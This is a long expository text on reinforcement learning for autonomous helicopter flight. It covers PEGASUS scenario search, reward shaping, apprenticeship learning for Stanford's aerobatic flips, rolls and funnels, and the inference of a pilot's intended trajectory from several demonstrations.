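They preferred the saturating cost because a few large errors can dominate an average of squared errors. If one simulated flight in 30 is 25 metres off, it adds 21 points to the average cost, as much as if all 30 flights were 4.6 metres off. The optimiser then adjusts the controller mainly to deal with large displacements, and the cost is lowest when the helicopter rushes back towards the target.

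With the saturating cost, the same stray flight adds only a third of a point. Precision near the target matters more, since tightening the hover from one metre to half a metre lowers the cost by 3 points instead of 0.75. Far away the curve is almost flat, and coming in from 25 metres to 24 lowers the cost by about a thousandth of a point. The helicopter can therefore return gently. Returning still lowers the total, because the cost falls once the helicopter is close, but the simulated flight has to last long enough for it to get there.

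LQR's solution requires a quadratic cost, so it cannot use a cost of this shape, but a search over ten numbers can use any cost that a computer can calculate.

Because of the ceiling, however, a helicopter that has flown off altogether scores hardly worse than one ten metres out of place. Bagnell and Schneider therefore added a penalty of a million points for any simulated flight that left the region covered by their data. Even a one in a thousand chance of leaving it adds 1,000 points to the expected penalty, so the search effectively rules out any controller that strays so far.

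The penalty addresses an optimiser's tendency to choose states that look better in the model than they really are, a weakness that Ross and Bagnell later analysed. It does not specify where the helicopter should be.

### Fixing the gusts in advance

Before the Berkeley and Stanford team flew another R-50 in 2003, they had to make the search for a controller work. Each simulated flight includes random gusts, so the same controller gets a different score each time. Ng and colleagues tried the natural remedy of averaging several flights, but they could not learn any reasonable controller for their helicopter that way.

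Suppose, for example, that one controller scores 1 point higher than another on average, and random gusts shift the score of each flight by about 10 points either way. After 30 flights each, the worse controller will still have the higher average about 35% of the time. A search that improves a controller in small steps has to make thousands of such comparisons, and many of them will favor the worse controller.

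When both controllers fly through the same 30 sequences of gusts, most of the luck cancels out, because a hard sequence lowers both scores and an easy one raises them. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99, the worse controller scores higher in fewer than one in 10,000 comparisons.

In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2000) built a search method on this idea. A program that simulates random gusts generates a random number, then uses it with the present state and the command to calculate the next state. Ng and Jordan drew all the random numbers before the search began. They called each list of numbers, together with a starting state, a *scenario*, and tested every candidate controller on the same scenarios. The average score then depended only on the controller's adjustable numbers, so standard hill-climbing methods could search for its peak. According to Ng and colleagues, Bagnell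 and Schneider had also used PEGASUS for their cyclic controls.

The search could find a controller that works well only in the chosen scenarios. Ng and Jordan proved that when there are finitely many possible commands, a polynomial number of scenarios is enough to estimate the value of every controller in a class to within $\varepsilon$, with high probability. The controller with the best estimate is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. The required number of scenarios depends on how flexible the class is and how far ahead the rewards matter, but not on the number of states. An earlier method by Kearns, Mansour and Ng needed simulations that grew exponentially with the length of the task.

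A helicopter has infinitely many possible commands because a stick can sit at any angle. In this case, a simple class of controllers is not enough to guarantee that PEGASUS estimates their values accurately. Ng and Jordan gave a counterexample in which every action has an even chance of winning or losing a point, so its true value is zero. The simulator determines the result by checking whether a random number falls inside a complicated set that covers half of the interval from 0 to 1, with a different set for each action. However many random numbers the engineer fixes in advance, some action wins on all of them, and PEGASUS gives that action a value of 1.

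The theorem for infinitely many commands excludes such cases by also requiring smoothness. A small change in the state or the random numbers must cause only a limited change in what happens next, and the reward must vary smoothly with the state. Simulated gusts fit this description well, because a small change in the random numbers makes them push the helicopter only slightly more or less. Ng and Jordan also deliberately scrambled the random numbers in a small maze with 65,536 possible controllers, and the search found slightly worse controllers, as the theory predicted.

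### Hovering, and a crash made of missing data

The Berkeley and Stanford simulator used locally weighted regression. It predicted what the helicopter would do next by fitting a linear formula to recorded flight data, giving more weight to moments that more closely resembled the present one. Ng and colleagues wrote some physics into the model so that it would need less data. They built in the strength of gravity and the effect of velocity on position, and set the direct effect of roll on forward speed to zero. Three extra variables represented the delay between a command and the helicopter's response.

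They laid out the controller by hand as well, deciding which measurements should influence which control. The forward and backward cyclic command, for instance, was

$$u_1 = w_1 + w_2\, e_x + w_3 \tanh(w_4\, e_x) + w_5\, \dot x + w_6\, \theta$$

where $e_x$ is the forward position error, $\dot x$ the forward speed and $\theta$ the pitch angle. The $\tanh$ function levels off for large inputs, which lets the controller react firmly to small errors without reacting in proportion to large ones. PEGASUS had only to find the weights, the $w$s, and it did so using 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds each. Two search methods worked. One followed the slope of the score uphill, and the other made random changes to the weights and kept those that helped.

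The hovering reward was the quadratic formula given earlier, plus a penalty for crashing. The regression breaks down when the simulated helicopter is far from anything in the recorded flights, because every data point then gets a weight of practically zero (in the algebra, a matrix becomes impossible to invert). When that happened, the program registered a crash, stopped the simulation and subtracted 50,000 points. A simulated "crash" therefore meant that the helicopter had gone where the pilot had not flown, whether or not it was near the ground. The Carnegie Mellon penalty of a million served much the same purpose.

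This term broke the smoothness that the theory requires, since an arbitrarily small change in the weights could turn a safe flight into a crash and lower the score by 50,000 points. Ng and colleagues reported that the jumps made the slope of the score harder to calculate reliably. They added safeguards from ordinary numerical practice, such as checking after each step that the score had gone up and trying a smaller step if it had not. Ng and Jordan had noted that other assumptions can cover some discontinuous rewards, so the jump does not by itself rule out a guarantee.

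The learned controller kept the helicopter stable on its first flight. Earlier, a controller designed by $\mu$-synthesis, a method meant to tolerate errors in the model, had flown the same helicopter in simulation but not in the air, and two other standard design methods had failed on a similar aircraft. Ng and colleagues took these results as a sign that the problem was hard and warned against judging the methods by them.

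They also compared their controller with a pilot whom Yamaha had trained and licensed to fly the R-50. Over the 30 seconds they plotted, the helicopter held its position and speed more steadily under the computer than under the pilot. The comparison covers only one pilot and one short hover. The computer also had better information, since it received position estimates with a resolution of two centimetres 50 times a second, while a pilot on the ground has to judge by eye.

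### Harmless lag

Hovering needs one fixed target. For a harder test, Ng and colleagues took three manoeuvres from the annual contest of the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the largest organisation for model helicopter pilots that they knew of. They chose the first three from Class III, the division for the most advanced pilots:

- a triangle flown backwards, with two pirouettes (turns on the spot) along its base
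- a circle flown with the nose always pointing at the centre
- a vertical rectangle with two pirouettes in opposite directions, one halfway up and one halfway down

The simplest way to make a hovering controller travel is to move its target. The computer sets the target at one point, then a fraction of a second later at a point slightly further along, and the helicopter follows. Ng and colleagues saw in advance that it would be a mistake to keep the hovering reward too and penalise the squared distance to the moving target.

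A helicopter following a moving target almost always trails behind it. Suppose it flies along a straight line, two metres behind the target. With a weight of 1 on each squared error, it loses 4 points at every moment, even though it never leaves the line. A second controller tracks the target more aggressively and halves the lag, but the helicopter swings a metre to one side.

| Controller | Lag | Sideways error | Cost by distance to target | Cost by distance to path |
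|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 2 m | 0 m | 4 | 0 |
| Aggressive | 1 m | 1 m | 2 | 1 |

The moving-target formula gives a better score to the aggressive controller, although anyone watching would prefer the smooth one, because a one-second delay doesn't change the shape of a manoeuvre. The optimiser would have made the helicopter fly harder, with larger errors in other directions, to remove a delay that counted as an error only under the formula.

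So Ng and colleagues measured the distance to the path instead. At each moment the program estimated which point on the intended path the helicopter had reached and penalised the squared distance to that point. Where a path crossed or retraced itself, the program had to avoid matching the helicopter to the wrong part.

Once the reward no longer depended on the moving target, Ng and colleagues could move the target however they liked, and they used this freedom on the upper edges of the triangle. The R-50 climbs almost as soon as the collective control goes up, but it has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. If the target moves diagonally upwards, the helicopter rises too early and its path bows outwards instead of following the straight edge. The engineers briefly delayed the vertical part of the target's motion and used the search to set the length of the delay. The helicopter then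 followed the edge more closely, even though the target itself was off the path.

### Paying for progress

If the reward penalised only distance from the path, a helicopter could hover at the start indefinitely without penalty. The reward therefore also had to favour reaching the end.

Bonuses for progress can also lead to unintended behavior. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training a computer to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. One of their early reward functions rewarded the rider for approaching the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, and the rider learned to circle near the start. A helicopter could collect the same kind of bonus by flying back and forth along one edge of a triangle.

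Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form starts with a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, any function that gives each state a number, such as the distance covered along the path. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then, as the lecture notes *Inverse RL* write it,

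$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount that makes later rewards count a little less. Moving to a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs one. Adding such a bonus is called *potential-based shaping*.

It leaves the best controller unchanged because the bonuses cancel when a whole flight is added up. Over a flight through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the discounted total is

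$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

The first bracket adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. Every later term cancels in the same way, so if the potential is bounded and the flight goes on forever, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This depends on where the flight started, not on how the controller flew, so every controller's expected total shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The shuttling helicopter gains nothing, because a trip from potential 0 to 1 and back earns $\gamma$ on the way out and loses $\gamma$, after discounting, on the way back.

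Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant, can make a worse controller optimal in some system. An engineer who knows more about the particular system can make more kinds of change without altering which controllers are best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later gave the full set of changes that preserve the best controllers in each task.

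Ng and colleagues chose a potential that increases along the path, so the helicopter earned a positive reward for moving forward. Under a strict reading of the theorem, though, shaping cannot remove the loophole, because if hovering at the start is among the best policies without the bonus, it is still among the best with it.

The way out is that simulated flights end. If the program stops after $H$ steps, the cancellation leaves a second term, and the bonuses add up to

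$$\gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

A helicopter that is further along the path when the simulation stops now scores higher. The remaining term need not be small: with a discount of 0.998 and 500 steps, the settings Ng and Jordan used for a bicycle, it is still 37% of the final potential. PEGASUS compares only the total scores of whole flights, so the shaping amounted to a single reward for the distance covered by the end. The moving target also helped, because a controller designed to follow it was unlikely to stay at the start.

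The bicycle gives a clearer measure of how well this combination works. Ng and Jordan used Randløv and Alstrøm's simulator, with a goal one kilometre away and a shaping reward that penalised the rider for moving away from it. They ran the search ten times with only 30 scenarios and tested the ten controllers on 500 rides. The longest ride was about 1.07 kilometres. Randløv and Alstrøm had reported rides of about 7 kilometres to the same goal, because their riders often took very winding routes, and their best ride ever was about 1.7 kilometres.

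Ng and colleagues retrained the controller with the new reward and added connections to correct for two side effects, the sideways drift in large turns and the swing of the nose in a climb. They reported that the R-50 then flew all three contest manoeuvres "fairly accurately". They published plots and videos of the flights but no contest score, so they could claim that a learned controller was able to fly the advanced manoeuvres, but not that it could beat the pilots who entered.

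### Upside down in 72 hours

The Stanford group next applied the method to sustained inverted hovering, using a smaller helicopter, the Bergen Industrial Twin. The symmetries that had reduced the data needed for the R-50 hold for changes in position and compass heading but not for turning the aircraft upside down, so the team needed new data and a new controller.

*Inverted Autonomous Helicopter Flight Via Reinforcement Learning* describes the same steps as before, starting with fitting a model to flight data and ending with testing the learned controller on the aircraft. Ng and his co-workers used 391 seconds of flight data, and they designed and flew the controller within 72 hours.

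The short time matters more than the manoeuvre for judging the method. The search and most of the software carried over, so people had to supply only new flight data and a description of the new task. But the 72 hours do not include the years spent on the search method, and inverted hovering is easy to describe. Unlike a flip, it still has one fixed position as its goal, which can be expressed by a formula much like the one for upright hovering.

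### Aerobatics from pilots' habits

By then another group had flown flips and rolls by computer, without reinforcement learning. In his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Autonomous Aerobatic Maneuvering of Miniature Helicopters*, Gavrilets (2003) reported what he believed were the first fully computer-controlled aerobatic manoeuvres by a helicopter of any size.

The aircraft, an X-Cell with a rotor about five feet across, was part of the reason. Halving a helicopter's length cuts its resistance to being turned by a factor of 32, but its rotor thrust by only a factor of 8. Some small models can also produce two or three times the thrust they need to carry their weight, and their stiff rotor heads pass strong turning forces to the body. The learned controllers of 2001 and 2003 flew a Yamaha R-50, which was unsuited to aerobatics. It is about ten times heavier than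 the X-Cell, has a more flexible rotor head and cannot manoeuvre nearly as sharply.

Gavrilets and his colleagues recorded expert pilots performing each manoeuvre several times and studied their stick movements. They found that straight-line segments could approximate the roll rate the pilot commanded during an axial roll, a full turn about the helicopter's long axis. They turned this pattern into a schedule of roll rates for the computer to follow. They wrote another schedule, with both roll and pitch, for the split-S, in which the helicopter rolls onto its back and then flies half a loop downwards, leaving in the opposite direction.

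Gavrilets, Mettler and Feron, in *Human-inspired control logic for automated maneuvering of miniature helicopter*, describe the control logic as a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few modes and switches between them by fixed rules. A conventional controller flies the helicopter steadily until it reaches the right speed and height. The manoeuvre logic takes over for the roll or the split-S, and the conventional controller then recovers steady flight. A controller that has been switched off can retain outdated corrections, so the engineers reset its memory at each handover to avoid a jolt. The helicopter could also go directly from one manoeuvre to another, and in one flight it followed a split-S with a hammerhead, a steep climb that ends in a turn of the nose and a dive.

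This approach produced aerobatics several years before the Stanford group's learned controllers did. Those controllers used the pilot's flying only to learn how the aircraft responded, while the MIT engineers also took the plan of the manoeuvre from it. But the engineers had to do the learning themselves, by studying the recordings, deciding which habits mattered and writing a separate program for each manoeuvre. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) credited the MIT group with a stall-turn (another name for the hammerhead), a split-S and an axial roll, but noted that it remained hard to design a system that could fly arbitrary aerobatics as well as an expert.

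John Montgomery and George Bekey had tried to automate that step in 1998 with a method they called "teaching by showing". A teacher operated the helicopter, and a program used the recorded data to generate and tune a controller made of fuzzy rules (such as "if the drift is fast, push back firmly") and a neural network. The method did not require anyone to work out a dynamics model of the aircraft. It was close to behavioural cloning and, like it, was weak in states the teacher had not reached.

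## Flight tests with a reward adjusted to match a pilot, 2006

In 2006 Abbeel and colleagues at Stanford recorded a pilot's flying and ran the 2004 feature-matching algorithm on the recording to find the weights of a reward function. The algorithm often produced weights that were too dangerous to fly with, so the team chose the weights by hand, using the pilot's flight as a guide. With those weights, an XCell Tempest, a competition model helicopter about 1.4 metres long, flew flips, rolls and funnels.

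### Four manoeuvres without a pause

In a forward flip, the helicopter rotates nose-down through 360 degrees, ideally while staying in one place. An axial roll is the same manoeuvre about the helicopter's long axis. In a funnel, the helicopter flies sideways in a circle at speed, with its tail or nose pointing at the centre.

The MIT helicopter had already performed a roll, but it did so in forward flight, and a conventional controller steadied it afterwards. The Stanford helicopter repeated its flips and rolls back to back, so errors from one flip carried over into the next, and the controller had to correct them while the aircraft was still turning over.

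The sensors were much less accurate upside down, so all the data for the dynamics model came from upright flight. For the flips and rolls, the team used five minutes of flight in which the pilot swept each control back and forth. Inverted hovering in 2003 had needed its own flight data. The new model avoided the need for inverted data by predicting accelerations relative to the helicopter's body and treating gravity separately. Once gravity is subtracted, the forces on the helicopter are roughly the same whichever way up it is, so a model fitted to upright flight could also predict accelerations during the inverted half of a flip.

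That model was accurate enough for the flips and rolls at the first attempt, but the funnels took more work. A hovering rotor sits in air it has already pushed down, which reduces its lift, and a fast-moving helicopter leaves that air behind. Abbeel and colleagues added a term for the extra lift and recorded the pilot flying funnels. They then needed two rounds of the 2005 loop of test flights and refitting.

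### Twenty-four features and an impossible flip

The reward function was a weighted sum of 24 squared features. Twelve measured errors from the target position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. Four measured the size of the commands, and four measured how much each command had changed since the previous step, a tenth of a second earlier. The last four measured running totals of past errors.

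The helicopter has only four controls, so it cannot remove every error at once, and the weights determine which errors it tolerates. Coates, Abbeel and Ng explain in *Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control* (2009) that an error with too little weight can grow until the helicopter reaches states that the model predicts badly, while too much weight makes the controller respond to the error with commands large enough to be unsafe.

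The choice was more delicate for the flips and rolls because the engineers had written a target trajectory in which the helicopter turned over while staying at one point in space. A real helicopter cannot do this, because halfway to inverted its rotor thrust is horizontal and does not hold it up. In half a second without lift it loses 1.2 metres of height, which it regains by using negative collective once it is upside down.

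Some error is therefore unavoidable. Suppose a manoeuvre must produce errors in height and angle that add up to 3 units, and the penalty is a weighted sum of their squares. With equal weights, the penalty is smallest when each error is 1.5 units. If height has twice the weight of angle, it is smallest with 1 unit of height error and 2 of angle error. But if the helicopter can fly the target exactly, both errors can be zero, and the weights matter only when a gust or a flaw in the model pushes the helicopter off course.

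The impossible target also interfered with computing the controller. Abbeel and colleagues used an iterative form of LQR, in which each round starts from the path simulated in the previous one. For flips and rolls, the first controller was unstable in the simulator, and the process never converged.

They worked around this problem by starting with a fictional helicopter that was trivially easy to control. Its next state was 99.9% the target state and 0.1% the real model's prediction. They then reduced the target's share to zero over successive rounds, so that each controller gave the next one a reasonable starting path.

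### Weights that were unsafe to fly

Abbeel and colleagues reported that, on the helicopter, the reward weights Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm produced along the way were "often unsafe to fly". Coates, Abbeel and Ng later specified that the danger was in the early rounds, before the algorithm had converged. Neither paper gives an example of unsafe weights or explains what was wrong with them.

This may happen because the loop chooses weights to separate the pilot from the controllers it already has, and such weights need not produce good flying. If those controllers resemble the pilot in everything except holding position, nearly all the weight goes on position, and the next controller responds to a small drift with violent commands. Later rounds would compensate for this.

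The weights could also have the wrong sign, because the 2004 loop does not require the weight on an error to be a penalty. If the pilot drifts further than the controllers do, the weights that most favour the pilot will reward drifting. Syed and Schapire's version, published a year after these flights, prevents this by fixing the sign of each weight in advance. The Stanford team may have excluded such weights anyway, since LQR has to penalise errors and commands.

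There were two reasons for the team not to run the whole loop in the simulator and fly only the final controller. First, the 2004 guarantee applies to a mixture that may include early controllers, or to some member of the collection that an engineer has to identify. Second, a controller that matches the pilot in a simulator may not match the pilot in the air, and only a flight test can show whether it does.

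### Adjusting the weights by hand

Abbeel and colleagues still compared the helicopter's flying with the pilot's, but they chose the reward weights by hand instead of automatically. After a test flight, they looked for the features on which the two differed most and raised or lowered the weights on those. In an example from Coates, Abbeel and Ng, the controller holds position more closely than the pilot but uses larger commands to do it, so the engineer would increase the penalty on commands and decrease the one on position error. The team reported that a few rounds were enough.

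The original loop computes a new set of weights in every round, which may differ greatly from the last. An engineer working by hand starts from weights already tested in flight and changes one or two of them, which makes a sudden jump to dangerous behaviour less likely. However, the 2004 theorem does not guarantee that these adjustments will converge or end with a controller close to the pilot.

The 2006 paper describes the reward adjustment from start to finish only for the forward flip. The team first spent about an hour choosing the entries of $Q$ and $R$, the tables of weights in LQR, until the controller could flip indefinitely in the simulator. The controller oscillated on the real helicopter, which the pilot's flips did not do, so the team increased the penalty on changing the commands from one step to the next. This produced the final controller. They used the same weights for the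 rolls.

A penalty on the size of the commands would have been a poor substitute for a penalty on changes in them, because it can be the same for steady and jerky control. Suppose a control runs from −1 to 1. Holding it at 0.5 and switching it between 0.5 and −0.5 at every step both give a squared command of 0.25 at each step. The squared change between steps, however, is 0 when the control is held steady and 1 when it is switched back and forth.

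The paper does not identify what caused the oscillation. The simulator already included the two things that most affected performance in simulated tests, sensor noise and the delay from filtering out the rotor's vibration. The cause was probably something the simulator lacked or represented badly, in which case a longer search in the simulator would not have revealed the problem.

### Planning the fast movements first

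The design already penalized changes in commands before the flip oscillated. Early controllers without this penalty had switched rapidly between high and low commands and flown poorly. Adding it worked well for the funnels, but flips and rolls require some fast changes. The collective, for instance, has to reverse as the helicopter turns over, and a strong penalty on all changes would reduce the jitter but also slow that reversal.

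Abbeel and colleagues therefore designed these controllers in two phases. In the first, the computer worked out the sequence of commands that would be best if there were no noise at all. In the second, it designed the controller that would actually fly, and treated each command $u_t$ as the planned command $\bar u_t$ plus a correction $d_t$:

$$u_t = \bar u_t + d_t$$

The penalty then applied to $(d_t - d_{t-1})^2$, the squared change in the correction, instead of $(u_t - u_{t-1})^2$.

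Suppose the plan moves the collective from 0.5 to −0.5 in one step, and a gust requires a correction of +0.1 at the same time. The command then changes by −0.9. The simple penalty for this change would be 0.81, and the controller could avoid most of it by reversing more slowly. The two-phase penalty counts only the correction and is 0.01, so the helicopter can make its planned movements at full speed and still correct itself gently.

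The MIT engineers had also planned their rolls in advance, but they did so by studying a pilot's stick movements. Stanford's computer derived its plan from the dynamics model and the hand-written target. The pilot's flying affected that plan only through the model and the choice of weights.

### Errors that do not go away

An LQR controller gives a command in proportion to the error, so it can counter a steady wind only if a steady error remains. In the one-dimensional hover from earlier, uncorrected drift grows at a rate of 1 per second and the gain is 2.4. If the wind adds a steady 1 metre per second, the helicopter comes to rest where the wind and the correction balance, $1/(2.4-1) \approx 0.7$ metres from its target position.

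Errors in orientation are more serious because the controller relies on a linear approximation made near a particular orientation. As the helicopter turns away from that orientation, the approximation becomes less accurate, so the commands suit the helicopter's actual state less well and the error grows.

To deal with this, the team added *integral terms*, running totals of past orientation errors, and penalised those as well. Older errors in the total shrink by 1% at each step, so at ten steps a second an error's contribution halves in about seven seconds. If the heading is stuck 10 degrees off, the total reaches about 95 after one second and 630 after ten. The controller therefore corrects a lasting error more and more strongly, while an error that swings evenly from side to side mostly cancels out.

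The funnels required a running total of heading errors. Without it, the helicopter pointed 20 to 40 degrees off its intended heading, and the controllers often failed entirely. The totals seemed to matter less for flips and rolls. A running total of position errors brought no benefit, and increasing its weight often made the controller unstable. The engineers thus chose some of the features by trial before deciding how to weigh them.

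### Twelve circuits of a funnel

In a tail-in funnel the helicopter leans back, so that part of its rotor thrust points towards the centre of the circle. If the thrust is $T$, the mass $m$ and the angle of lean $\theta$, the upward part of the thrust has to support the weight, $T\cos\theta = mg$, and the inward part has to bend the path into a circle, $T\sin\theta = mv^2/r$. Dividing the second equation by the first removes both the thrust and the mass:

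$$\tan\theta = \frac{v^2}{rg}$$

Abbeel and colleagues used a speed of 5.3 metres per second and a circle with a radius of 5 metres. That gives $\tan\theta = 28.1/49.05 \approx 0.57$, so the helicopter has to lean by about 30 degrees. The rotor has to produce 15% more thrust than in a hover. At twice the speed on the same circle, the helicopter would have to lean by 66 degrees.

The helicopter flew twelve circuits with a root-mean-square error of 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. This kind of average gives extra weight to large errors. According to Abbeel and colleagues, expert pilots can sustain that accuracy for at most two circuits. The nose-in funnels were similarly repeatable, though the paper gives no separate figures.

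An error of 1.5 metres is large for a circle with a radius of 5 metres, but the helicopter completes a circuit in only about six seconds. In a quarter of a second it travels 1.3 metres and turns through 15 degrees, so some of the error may be harmless lag, which Ng and colleagues chose not to penalise in 2003. The published averages do not separate lag from straying off the circle.

The flips and rolls were reliable but less polished, and the 2006 paper reports no position errors for them. In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues called the funnels "expert-level" and the flips and rolls "novice-level". The target trajectories may explain the difference. A funnel is a steady motion, and an engineer can use a short formula to make its speed, radius and angle consistent with each other, while the target for the flip was impossible to fly. Adjusting the weights could spread the resulting errors more sensibly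 but could not remove them.

### Failure or diagnosis?

Inverse reinforcement learning was meant to spare engineers the job of choosing weights, and it failed to do that here. For the flip, the engineers had already spent an hour choosing weights before they compared the helicopter with the pilot. The only change they reported afterwards was a larger penalty on jerky commands, a standard remedy in control engineering that anyone who saw the helicopter oscillate might have tried.

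The method is easier to defend as a form of diagnosis. When a controller with 24 weights flies badly, the engineer has to work out which weight to change, in which direction and when to stop. A pilot's flight on the same aircraft helps with all of this because it shows what the aircraft can do. Without it, an engineer might have accepted some oscillation as unavoidable in a fast flip. The comparison also used real flights, so it could expose faults that did not appear in the simulator. Coates, Abbeel and Ng were still using the procedure to help choose weights in 2009.

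The second reading fits what the team did, but there is little evidence that the procedure helped. The 2006 paper has no table of weights or log of the trials, and it does not compare the hand-chosen weights with those the algorithm would have converged to. No second engineer tuned the same controller without the pilot's recording, so it is unclear how much time the recording saved. The successful flights show that the final weights were good enough for these manoeuvres, but the same weights found by trial and error would have worked just as well.

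The published summaries make the process sound more automatic than it was. Abbeel and colleagues wrote accurately in the abstract that the pilot's flying helped them find a reward function, but in the conclusion they credited apprenticeship learning algorithms with determining it. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary printed with the 2009 article, also describes learning the reward function from expert behaviour, including how to penalise deviations, and does not mention adjustment by hand. By then the team was computing its target trajectories from demonstrations, so the description fits how it obtained those targets better than how it set the reward weights.

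## Flight tests with manoeuvres inferred from several demonstrations, 2008 to 2010

No helicopter could fly the target trajectory used for the 2006 flips. In 2007 the Stanford group began taking its aerobatic targets from recordings of its pilot, Garett Oku, instead of writing them by hand. But Oku often drifted from his starting point during in-place flips, and a helicopter tracking such a recording would drift too.

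*Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*, a short workshop paper by Coates, Abbeel and Ng, noted that a controller that copies one demonstration can at best repeat it. But a pilot rarely makes the same mistake every time. If one attempt at a flip drifted north and the next drifted west, their pilot, Oku, probably meant to do neither. The group therefore recorded about ten attempts at each manoeuvre, picked the best five or so, and had a computer work out the flight Oku had intended. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) described the method in full.

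The dated videos on the project page of Stanford University show how the source of the targets changed:

| Date of video | Manoeuvre | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | Flips, rolls, funnels | Written by hand |
| June 2007 | Flips, rolls | One demonstration |
| September 2007 | Flips, tic-toc | Several demonstrations |
| November 2007 | First airshow | Several demonstrations |
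| November 2007 | Chaos | Demonstrations of a simpler manoeuvre |
| May 2008 | Autorotation landing | The pilot's best landing, slowed down |
| June 2008 | Second airshow | Several demonstrations |

### Why an average will not do

The obvious way to combine five recordings is to average them, moment by moment. Suppose that in two recordings the helicopter swings back and forth equally far, but one recording runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of the other. Their average is

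$$\tfrac12\big[\sin\theta + \sin(\theta + 90^\circ)\big] = \cos 45^\circ \,\sin(\theta + 45^\circ) \approx 0.71\,\sin(\theta + 45^\circ)$$

If two recordings of the helicopter swinging are a quarter of a cycle apart, their average swings only 71% as far as either one, and if they are half a cycle apart, they cancel and the average does not move. Small differences in pace are enough to cause this. If each swing takes 1 second in one attempt and 1.05 seconds in the other, the two are a quarter of a cycle apart after about five seconds and half a cycle apart after about ten.

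The second problem is that an average of the recordings can break the laws of physics, even if their timing matches perfectly. Suppose that at the same point in a manoeuvre the helicopter is level in one recording and leans by 60 degrees in the other, with equal rotor thrust. All of the thrust acts as lift in the first recording, and half of it does in the second. Averaging the two gives a lean of 30 degrees with 75% of the thrust acting as lift, but a real helicopter leaning by 30 degrees would get 87%. The average is therefore another target that the helicopter cannot fly.

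### One hidden path and several flawed copies

Coates, Abbeel and Ng instead assumed that behind all the recordings lay one hidden path, the manoeuvre Oku intended. They wrote down how that path could have produced the recordings and then worked backwards. Two equations carry most of the model:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + \beta_t + \text{noise}$$

$$y^k_j = z_{\tau^k_j} + \delta^k_j + \text{noise}$$

In the first equation, $z_t$ is the helicopter's state and control settings at time $t$ on the hidden path. The function $f$ is a crude dynamics model that the team had fitted to general flying, and $\beta_t$ is a correction to it. This equation keeps the path close to one a helicopter can fly, which averaging the demonstrations does not do.

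In the second equation, $y^k_j$ is what the instruments recorded at step $j$ of attempt $k$. It equals the hidden path at some time $\tau^k_j$, plus a drift $\delta^k_j$ and noise. The noise includes sensor errors and the pilot's small mistakes.

The times $\tau$ allow for differences in pace. The hidden path has about twice as many time steps as a recording, so one recorded step normally moves two steps along the path. The model also allows a move of one step where the pilot flew slowly, or three where the pilot flew fast. A recording can therefore run at between half and one and a half times the normal pace, and its pace can change along the way.

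Drift needs its own term because the noise in the model is independent from one moment to the next. Suppose the noise in position is typically one metre, and Oku's helicopter sits three metres east of its starting point for 200 steps in a row. Independent noise would almost never produce this, so the computer would move the hidden path east instead. The drift term changes only a little at each step but can build up over many, so it can account for the three metres. The team used it for position only.

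The correction $\beta_t$ compensates for errors in the crude dynamics model, which mispredicted vertical acceleration by as much as three times the acceleration of gravity in some aerobatic manoeuvres. The computer compares each recorded step with the model's prediction. If the prediction is wrong by the same amount at the same point in every attempt, the error probably reflects how the helicopter behaves there, and the hidden path has to allow for it. The computer treats an error that appears in only one attempt mainly as noise or drift.

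### Advice from the pilot

The method reduces errors that differ between attempts. If each of five attempts is off by about 2 metres and the errors are independent, their combined estimate is off by about 0.9 metres (2 divided by the square root of 5). But if Oku flies a metre too low every time, the error looks intentional from the recordings alone.

Coates and his co-workers therefore let the pilot add advice, in the form of extra, imprecise observations of the hidden path. For flips, rolls and tic-tocs, the advice was to stay in one place:

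$$0 = p(z_t) + \text{noise}$$

where $p(z_t)$ is the position at time $t$. Loops, by contrast, should lie in a single vertical plane. If $N$ is the direction perpendicular to the plane and $c$ is a constant, this becomes

$$c = N^{\top} p(z_t) + \text{noise}$$

The team gave similar advice for several other parts of the first airshow. For example, they specified that the hurricane, a fast backward funnel, should stay in a horizontal plane. Coates and colleagues compared the "stay in place" hint to what an instructor tells a beginner.

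The hand-written target of 2006 had applied the same instruction rigidly. The noise term turns the instruction into a preference, and the size of the term sets how far the path may depart from it. The computer can therefore find a path that stays roughly in place and is still consistent with the helicopter's dynamics.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, infer a reward function from demonstrations that need only be locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve the flight, although a very different flight might be better. The Stanford method does not need any attempt to be even locally optimal, but it works best when the attempts go wrong in different ways.

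### Solving for the path and the timing in turn

Finding the hidden path would be fairly easy if the computer knew which moment of each recording matched which moment of the path, and finding the matches would be easy if it knew the path. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with an evenly spaced match between each recording and the hidden path, and with default values for the amounts of noise.
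2. Estimate the hidden path with a Kalman smoother.
3. Re-estimate the amounts of noise from how badly the path fits the recordings, the dynamics and the advice.
4. Match each recording to the new path by dynamic time warping.
5. Re-estimate how often the recordings advance by one, two or three steps.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the results stop changing.

A *Kalman smoother* combines predictions and measurements, weighting each by its reliability. Suppose the dynamics model predicts a height of 10 metres with a variance of 1, and a recording shows 12 metres with a variance of 4. The prediction gets four times the weight, and the combined estimate is 10.4 metres. The smoother works forwards through the manoeuvre and then backwards, so that later measurements also improve the estimates of earlier moments. The result depends on the variances, so the algorithm estimates them instead of keeping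 its initial guesses.

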